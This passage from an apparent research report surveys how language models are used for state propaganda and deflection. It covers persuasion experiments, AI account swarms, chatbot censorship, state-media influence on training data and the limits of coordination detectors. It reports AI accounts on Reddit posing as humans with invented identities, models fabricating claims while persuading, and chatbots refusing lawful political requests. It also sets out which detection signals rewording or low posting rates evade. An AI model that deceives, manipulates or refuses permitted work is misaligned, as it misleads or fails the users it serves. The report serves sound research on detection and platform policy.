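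Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site's range of topics widened. They used a topic model like Sobolev's to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares, which is zero when an article is entirely about one topic and rises as the article covers more. The average entropy per article rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not that the site as a whole covered more, because a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage broadened. A second analysis found that the site also shifted its focus towards crime and guns, even after allowing for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

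To measure persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So the operators produced more articles without an obvious loss of quality.

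DC Weekly published routine articles to make the site look real, so that it could plant false stories, such as one about Volodymyr Zelensky buying yachts. Most of this activity was not deflection. Credibility matters for planting false stories, but as Wack and colleagues point out, it matters much less for a flood of content.

### Single articles and posts

Even an early language model could write persuasive propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the original article's main claim.

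| What respondents read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 article, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 article from a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best of three GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

The last figure probably overstates the model's persuasiveness. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic, and a top score is usually due partly to luck. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay for a survey.

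Several of the claims were the kind used in whataboutism, such as the claim that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. GPT-3 could therefore make Americans more likely to believe an accusation against their own country. But nobody in the experiment had first read an accusation against Iran or Russia, so the results don't show whether GPT-3's articles would make people care less about such an accusation.

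Later research suggests that a bigger model doesn't make one-off messages much more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared 24 models on ten political issues, from tiny ones up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found that each increase in size brought a smaller gain in persuasiveness. If a small model writes a post about as persuasively as a large one, operators can run it on their own computers and avoid the companies that could detect them, with little loss of persuasiveness.

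### Conversations

Newer models are more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. These percentages imply a shift of about 7 points on a 100-point scale for the message and about 10 for the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

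*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments are better evidence on conversation because they were much larger. They also found little benefit from tailoring, with information about the person adding less than half a point to the model's persuasive effect on average.

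Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while some psychological techniques made it less persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claims also became less accurate when models were told to use information. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time with that instruction, compared with 78% otherwise. Deliberately making things up didn't increase persuasion, so the errors seem to be more a by-product of making so many claims than a reason for the persuasion.

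*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found much the same mechanism in elections. People talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Their preferences changed more than preferences typically do after a video advert. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to ordinary politics. Much whataboutism fits a warning that David Rand, who worked on both this study and the British one, gave in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026): "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

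The newest experiments compare AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which British participants discussed a policy by text with either a person or a recent model, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues, prepare in advance and win up to £1,000. Many of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group changed opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

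| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage came mainly from writing longer replies faster. Its average reply was 294 words long and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, and whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

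Comment threads impose a similar length limit, since few people would read a 294-word reply to a post. But there the AI would be competing with paid commenters rather than champion debaters. The length-limited AI changed opinions by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as ordinary survey workers had in an earlier experiment. If that difference holds outside the laboratory, a model could still be more persuasive than the average paid commenter.

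Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also paid the participants, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few social media users would give an unknown account that much time.

Falling prices also matter more for conversation. At GPT-4's 2023 price, generating the AI's side of a typical conversation in these experiments, nearly 2,000 words, would have cost about 15 cents. At that rate, an operator would pay about $150,000 to talk to a million people, though finding that many people willing to reply would be harder than paying for the text.

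### What carries over to deflection

All these experiments tested whether a model could persuade people to accept a claim or support a policy or candidate. Deflection aims instead to stop people from thinking or talking about something, so the results only partly apply to it.

The most obvious use of a language model is to find a comparison. Chow and Levin found that whataboutism works best when it cites a recent misdeed similar to the alleged one, and a model with a search engine can look for one in seconds. This adds little for a foreign ministry. For example, Maria Zakharova had the Morales case ready the day after the Minsk arrests. It would help a junior commenter more, especially one who covers a dozen countries and can't read the local press. When no good precedent exists, a model may offer a strained or invented one. Readers might not notice, given how poorly participants spotted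 false claims. But Chow and Levin's comparisons were true and confirmed by fact-checkers, so their finding may not apply to invented ones. An invented precedent also gives the critic an easy reply.

A model's tendency to make many claims might also suit whataboutism, because it can list twenty American interventions as easily as one. This could work like Casey and Aikin's dishwasher argument, in which many small points together reduce support for a proposal that none of them refutes. But the claims in the experiments supported a position on the issue under discussion. Twenty facts about a different country might persuade people that the critic is a hypocrite, or they might make the evasion obvious.

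Deflection could even be harder in a conversation than in a post, because the other person can say, "That isn't what I asked." The AI in the British experiments never had to keep anyone away from a topic. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that its long, fast replies may have left people less opportunity to argue back, which would also make it harder to return to the original question.

Tailoring probably matters more for deflection than the experiments suggest. They tested whether a model is more persuasive when it knows a person's age or politics. A commenter who wants to divert a thread only needs to write something that fits the thread, in the right language. The trolls in Sobolev's study did this by hand when they answered a complaint about the food ban with a remark about growing olives in Crimea.

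Models can do this unnoticed on a live site. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and Reddit then banned the accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the accounts' 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads. In 43% of the comments, the model claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as being a trauma counsellor. Nearly two thirds of the comments appealed to personal experience.

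This analysis covers the accounts' tactics, not their effect, and the accounts were arguing rather than deflecting. It still shows that a few dozen automated accounts can write passable replies to more than a thousand different discussions, and diverting a thread may take little more than that. AI's persuasive effects fade, but this would matter less for deflection. A government that wants people to stop discussing an arrest may only need to distract them until the news turns to something else.

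The laboratory study of bad arguments closest to this question is *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025). It used language models to add emotional language to fallacious arguments, then asked people to identify the fallacies. Participants' scores for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%, but they found the arguments only slightly more convincing. The five types tested included personal attacks, which are related to whataboutism, but did not include whataboutism itself or red herrings. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) includes model-generated red herrings, but tests whether they fool other models, not people.

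*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* suggests that readers don't discount a message just because a machine wrote it. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that, in conversations about economic misconceptions, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. An operator therefore has more reason to hide that a government is behind an account than to hide the use of AI.

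### Swarms and the sceptics

Some researchers expect a larger change when models run whole networks of accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards a shared goal while varying what they write
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen
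- need little human supervision
- can operate across several platforms

They present most of the harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. A swarm could make an opinion look widespread by expressing it through seemingly independent accounts in different communities. In an argument about an arrest in Minsk, for example, dozens of apparent strangers could each ask why nobody had objected to the Morales case. Cheap machine-written spam could also make human conversation harder to find, and agents could harass critics until they gave up.

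Sceptics reply that a shortage of text never held influence operations back. Musser cites several who made this point before ChatGPT existed, and the operations that OpenAI has caught since then support them. When Rybar's operators posted tweets generated from a single prompt on different accounts, one got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that 400 people worked on Russia's 2016 election operation, which published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. That is only two or three items per person a week, whereas Musser's sources expected at least five posts an hour. Either the count leaves out most of the tweets and comments, or the staff spent most of their time on something other than writing, in which case a machine that only writes would have saved them little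 work.

Hackenburg and colleagues, who provide the strongest evidence of AI's persuasive power, partly agree with the sceptics. They point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more. Identity checks on platforms may also stop AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade.

The sceptics are right about text, but Schroeder and colleagues expect agents in a swarm to also find promising communities, win followers and like each other's posts. If that works, it addresses the actual bottleneck, which is influencing what people see. In the earlier example of a flooded hashtag, a reader's chance of seeing a genuine post depended heavily on how the platform ranked posts and not at all on how the junk was worded.

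Operators have long been able to buy likes and followers, so AI agents would be an improvement only if they gained them more cheaply or hid them better. Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents with varied language and posting times could escape detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. That is plausible, though each agent still needs an account, and often a phone number and an internet connection that don't link it to the others.

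There is little direct evidence either way. The Reddit accounts mostly posted one comment per thread, so they tested disguise rather than coordination. The service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 came closer, since it ran lasting personas for paying clients, but nobody has shown that it changed opinions. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) studies the false-consensus mechanism on a small scale by placing one person in a chat with three AI agents, all of which disagree with the person in some sessions. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to simulate entire campaigns, including who sees which posts. Simulations can show how far a swarm's posts might spread under given rules, but not how real people would react to them.

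A swarm of AI-run accounts might help a government deflect even if it persuaded nobody. Schroeder and colleagues expect that when machine-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking systems will rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. This would favour a foreign ministry, which has all three, over a witness who posts a video of an arrest from a new account. The video would be harder to find even if everyone recognised the machine-written posts as spam.

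## Do chatbots deflect on a state's behalf?

Some chatbots do, though researchers have documented refusals better than changes of subject. Chinese models refuse many questions about Chinese politics that other models answer, and in Chinese they often steer the user elsewhere instead. State media also influence American chatbots, through training data and probably through live search. Whether Russia has managed to plant false stories in chatbots is disputed. No audit seems to have counted how often chatbots engage in whataboutism, answering a question about one country's faults by raising another's.

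### Refusing, denying and changing the subject

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms "the nation's image", as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Developers must register a service before its public launch, and 611 services had registered by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Regulators also check how often models give appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. A bland answer might pass this check as easily as a refusal.

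Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They wrote the questions in June 2023, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 2, refused more than 2.8% of the time.

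Chinese-language training data can explain only part of this. Models tended to refuse more in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese models and others. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version that predated the 2023 rules. That fits a regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation was the cause.

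A bare refusal is closer to censorship than to deflection, because it withholds an answer without redirecting attention. Pan and Xu found refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I am unable", so a long evasion would have counted as an answer. They caught some evasions by also measuring the share of answers that left out the key facts. That share was about 22% for DeepSeek and 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models they checked.

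Some of these answers were denials. One model's answer was that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others were invented, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist. Others avoided the point. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one answer was that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law," with no mention of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Only this last kind resembles deflection, and Pan and Xu don't report how common it was.

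Some chatbot replies change the subject more clearly. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about the Chinese government's past public health failings, replied that it was important to focus on "positive achievements". Zhanggong's commenters might have given the same reply. In Pan and Xu's manual tests, Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared.

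### The same request about different countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* and counted deflections separately from refusals. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or criticising a policy. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused in English.

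| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models' refusals partly follow the pattern that King and colleagues found among Chinese censors, who worry more about collective action than about complaints. The models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, but 42% of requests to criticise one without mobilising anybody. They still refused plain criticism often, even though they could distinguish it from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that never refused to classify labelled plain criticism correctly 95% of the time.

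The same models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. For example, they pointed users to official channels or hedged so heavily that they gave little direct help. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the Chinese answers were. The 23% is provisional because disagreements among the AI reviewers who sorted the Chinese answers were still unresolved. It also includes some heavily qualified help that this report wouldn't count as deflection.

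Refusal and redirection can also occur in the same answer. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it withheld the advice and directed the user to officially approved channels. Although the user had asked for help and had not criticised anyone, the answer steered a possible complaint away from a public petition and towards channels where fewer people would see it.

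Results can also depend on how a user reaches a model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer purely financial questions. The models refused mainly because the accompanying text mentioned Chinese leaders. The paper warns that a model that never refused when accessed through an intermediary might still refuse through its developer's own service. Chinese operators who run a model on their own machines would avoid any filter that exists only in the developer's service.

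CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, instead measures how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. An earlier evaluation with fewer questions found that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading talking points in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These totals don't distinguish among denials, boasts and accusations against critics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers abilities and security but not political answers.

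### Refusals by American and Russian models

American models can also apply foreign governments' speech restrictions to people who live elsewhere. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, tested ten models from six companies, five of them American, using requests made from Australia. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that the models were less likely to criticise governments that restrict speech. Its *An Export We Don't Want* reports that, on average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of five restrictive countries and 14% of those about five freer ones.

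Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick warned in one refusal that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*. Such refusals are therefore avoidable, but they don't show that a government asked for them, because a developer's general caution about breaking local laws could have the same effect.

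Russian models show a pattern more like the Chinese one. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Not every refusal in the study was censorship, because it sometimes counted a model as refusing when the model said it didn't know who someone was.

### State media in the training data

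A government can influence a model without regulating its developer if the developer trains it on that government's media. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 1.6% of the dataset's 189 million Chinese documents shared long passages with such text, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere.

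Companies rarely disclose what they train their models on, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Chinese, on different kinds of Chinese text. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, its Chinese-language answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar topics had a weaker effect, so the result wasn't just due to training on more Chinese news. The original model had called China autocratic, but after training on 64,000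 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

That answer is a denial, since it stays on the subject. The experiment shows that state media can make a model more favourable to a government, but not that it makes a model change the subject.

Commercial models show a similar slant. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries that each have a language largely exclusive to them, models also tended to give answers more favourable to the governments of countries with less press freedom when the question was in the local language.

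People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, so the comparison between languages can't isolate the effect of state media. The training experiment makes state media a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody outside the companies can repeat it on a commercial model. Waight and colleagues have repeated the memorisation test and both language comparisons on newer models, with similar results. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional.

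### The Pravda network

Russia's case looks more deliberate. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, suspects that the articles are meant for AI models rather than people, and calls this "LLM grooming". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the model's training data, partly because of such concerns.

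Two audits in early 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether the tactic works: NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), published in a Harvard journal.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
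| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a falsehood | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | Confirming the claim |
| Answers that repeated a falsehood | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that cited Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The citation rates are fairly similar, so the chatbots in both audits seem to have found Pravda's pages about equally often. The audits differ greatly in how often the chatbots repeated the falsehoods. At least 95 of the 151 answers that NewsGuard counted as misinformation had no link to a Pravda story, though two of its chatbots never cite sources.

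The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request intended to produce misinformation. One question that assumed a false claim was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" He hadn't banned it, but six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, no chatbot cited a Pravda site.

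Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of its answers to neutral questions, 30% of its answers to leading ones and 65% of its answers to malicious requests. It would score 33% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 5% on a test with only neutral questions. These figures are only illustrative, because NewsGuard's report doesn't give separate rates for the three wordings. NewsGuard's test better shows what a propagandist can get from a chatbot, while a neutral test better shows what a curious reader is likely to see.

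Wording can't explain everything, since four chatbots repeated a false story as fact when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. The story was only about two weeks old when NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. By the time Alyukov and colleagues asked the same question on 22 April, search engines could find NewsGuard's report debunking it. UTS (2025), an Australian university, describes an informal retest in November in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both this claim and the one about Truth Social.

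Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were to narrow questions, 20 of them about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers argue that if grooming had succeeded, chatbots would have cited Pravda in answers to broader questions too.

But the two explanations overlap. Every invented story begins in a data void, because honest reporters haven't covered an event that never happened, and a network that publishes thousands of articles a day can fill the void first. Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes in *Talking points* that hostile states may target such gaps deliberately. Still, the audits are evidence against the idea that Pravda has broadly changed chatbots' answers about the war. They are also poor evidence that its articles have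 entered training data, since a chatbot that cited a two-week-old article almost certainly found it through live search.

### What a chatbot finds when it searches

Reliable publishers may be widening these gaps by blocking the software that collects web pages for AI companies. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in public training data. Among the English-language articles, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came after independent public broadcasters opted out of collection. State media of all kinds made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025.

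The United States contributed more English pages than any other country, 15.7 million compared with Russia's 8.3 million. More than half of the American pages came from outlets that the researchers' source now classes as state-controlled, after it reclassified the agency that runs Voice of America in 2025. Governments that aren't autocracies could therefore influence chatbots too, although page counts don't measure how much any government has changed a chatbot's answers.

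Li and colleagues also tested how searching state media affects a model's answers. They asked four older models about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. When a model could search only the media of the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language outlets, which mostly address foreigners. Searching the media of all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but the answers agreed with Wikipedia even less. These conditions are extreme, since real chatbots usually search a much wider range of sources. The closest real case is a question asked in a language whose websites mostly belong to one state.

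## What can platforms do against deflection, and how well does it work?

Platforms can do a fair amount about the fake accounts that spread deflection, but very little about deflection itself. Software still recognises whataboutism too unreliably for platforms to police it, and honest people use it too. Removing covert networks probably keeps them small but rarely stops them. Labels, notes and training videos have modest effects, and only one published trial of such training seems to have covered whataboutism.

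### Looking for deflection in the text

Researchers train software to recognise deflection on texts in which people have marked examples. Much of this material comes from public competitions. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) describes an early one, which covered 18 propaganda techniques and defined whataboutism and red herrings separately. The organisers chose techniques that people could judge from the article alone. This made the marking practical but excluded the outside facts needed to judge whether a comparison is fair.

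The best-known competition, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), used 536 news articles in which professional annotators had marked 8,981 passages. Whataboutism, red herrings and straw men (distorted versions of an opponent's argument) were so rare that the organisers merged them into one class. They scored the teams by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found). On the task of naming the technique in passages already marked as propaganda, the winning team scored 0.62 overall but 0.25 on the merged class, and no team reached 0.29 on that class.

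One of the organisers' examples of whataboutism is a sentence pointing out that Donald Trump, who was threatening North Korea, had avoided military service himself. A newspaper columnist could write such a sentence in good faith.

Labelled examples of deflection are still scarce. In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar marked 3,922 passages in Indian news articles, of which 42 were whataboutism and 44 were red herrings. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) excluded any technique that made up less than 2% of its training data, so it counted appeals to hypocrisy but not whataboutism or red herrings. The detector in *When Agents Persuade* (2026) scored 0.82 on six techniques, not including whataboutism.

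*Paying Attention to Deflections* (Phi, Salek Faramarzi and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for studying whataboutism, with 1,642 YouTube comments and 1,202 replies to tweets. Three annotators watched each video or read each Twitter conversation before judging the comments. The best detection method compared each comment with others from the same discussion, because the same words can be a fair challenge in one thread and a deflection in another. Adding the video's transcript made the results worse. Irony was a common source of errors. GPT-3.5 recognised textbook examples of whataboutism but struggled when people phrased it differently.

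| Test | What the software had to judge | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| *SemEval-2020 Task 11* | Which technique a marked passage uses | 0.29 (merged class) |
| Phi and colleagues, YouTube | Whether a comment is whataboutism | 0.58 |
| Phi and colleagues, Twitter | Whether a reply is whataboutism | 0.75 |
| Creanga and colleagues | Whether an article contains the technique anywhere | 0.43 (merged class) |

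The last row comes from *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026), which gave whole SemEval articles to commercial language models. Gemini Flash 2.5 did best on the merged class, just ahead of GPT-4o. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Finding the exact passage is harder. When Afroz and colleagues required models to do this, even one trained on the SemEval examples averaged only 0.24 across all techniques.

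The Twitter score of 0.75 makes the method look more usable than it would be on ordinary replies, because it comes from threads chosen as likely to contain whataboutism. The method found 78% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 16% of the other replies. If a platform ran it on a million ordinary replies, 2% of which were whataboutism, it would correctly flag 15,600 and wrongly flag about 157,000, so about ten out of eleven flags would be mistakes.

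Better models could reduce those mistakes, but detecting whataboutism doesn't show whether a comment belongs to an influence operation. Phi and colleagues found that commenters seldom used whataboutism to defend themselves against criticism and more often used it to complain about media bias or the other side in American politics. One reply to Volodymyr Zelensky, labelled as whataboutism, raised alleged Ukrainian war crimes and argued that all war crimes should be prosecuted. A perfect classifier would flag that reply whether a Russian troll or a sincere pacifist had written it.

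### Looking for accounts that act together

The alternative is to ignore what the posts argue and look for accounts that behave too much alike. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, describe a typical procedure for Telegram, where the accounts are public channels:

1. Choose something to compare, such as wording, links or posting times.
2. For each pair of channels, count the posts that match within a set period, such as an hour.
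3. Divide the number of matches by √(*n*₁ × *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. The result is the strength of the tie between them.
4. Score each channel by adding up its five strongest ties, and investigate the channels with the highest scores.

The division matters because busy news channels inevitably publish similar posts. If two channels publish 2,000 posts each and share 100 matches, the tie is 0.05. If they publish 100 posts each and share 20 matches, it is 0.20, which is much more suspicious. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) uses a similar network but discards weak ties and accounts without enough close matches to avoid accusing genuine users.

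Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how well this works against AI. They took real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added invented channels that spread fictional stories written by a language model. They posted nothing on Telegram. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen fake channel above a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

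| What the method compares | Score when AI rewords every post |
|---|---|
| Identical text | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Similar words, in stories with distinctive names | 0.86 to 0.93 in most tests |
| Similar meaning, even across languages | 1.00 |
| Posting times, if the channels post within minutes of each other | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Links, if the posts share one | Perfect |

Searching for identical text had worked perfectly on copied posts but failed once the posts were reworded. Rewording did not affect the signals from timing and links, though these are available only when a campaign leaves such traces. Comparing the meaning of posts worked on every campaign in which each channel pushed its story four times a day. When each channel pushed its story only once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake.

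This is more encouraging for efforts against flooding than against persuasion, because a campaign can't bury a discussion by posting once a day. However, each of these campaigns repeated a single story, whereas the #GenocideGames accounts posted about romance and football. Posts about unrelated subjects have no common meaning to detect, so investigators would have to rely on timing, the shared hashtag and the accounts' histories.

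The method that compared meanings could catch quiet campaigns, but to find eight out of ten fake channels in the hardest case, it also flagged nearly 17% of the genuine ones, or about four genuine channels for every fake one. It flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 16% of pro-Russian channels, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A method that compared words had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the percentages are rough. The mistakes mostly affected channels that repeat the same sources, which is a legitimate way to run a news channel.

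Detection may get harder as ordinary people use AI to write. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the genuine channels with simulated ones run by a language model, the simulated channels resembled each other so much that no method could pick out the campaign. Real users are unlikely to become that uniform. AI-writing detectors wouldn't help much either, since *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) notes that they can become less accurate with other languages, other models and paraphrased text.

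### Why rules should target deception

Platforms make mistakes both when they judge how accounts behave and when they judge what posts say, but mistakes about behavior are far easier to correct. If software flags a hundred accounts for acting alike, the company can check their login records, devices and payment details to find out whether they are what they claim to be. But it has no records that can settle whether a post's comparison between two countries is fair.

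This strengthens the case for punishing deceptive behaviour and leaving deflecting content alone. Similarity between posts is a reason to investigate but not enough to reach a conclusion, because activists also post the same slogans at the same time. Text classifiers could still help researchers estimate how common whataboutism is, if the researchers correct for the classifiers' errors.

The main drawback of such a rule is that it does not cover open deflection, whether by a foreign ministry or a real YouTuber. In those cases, platforms have to rely on giving readers more information.

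### Removing networks

Removal has not stopped Spamouflage. Google reported disrupting more than 50,000 instances of the network's activity in 2022 and more than 65,000 in 2023, so the operators were clearly replacing what they lost. The network also kept its old tactics as it added new ones. Warren and colleagues found that it dropped only one major topic in more than five years, the Hong Kong protests, around the time platforms shut down many of its accounts in late 2019. They don't know whether the removals were the reason.

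They can do so quickly. Platforms reportedly removed many of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts in October 2025, but accounts were still using its hashtags in November.

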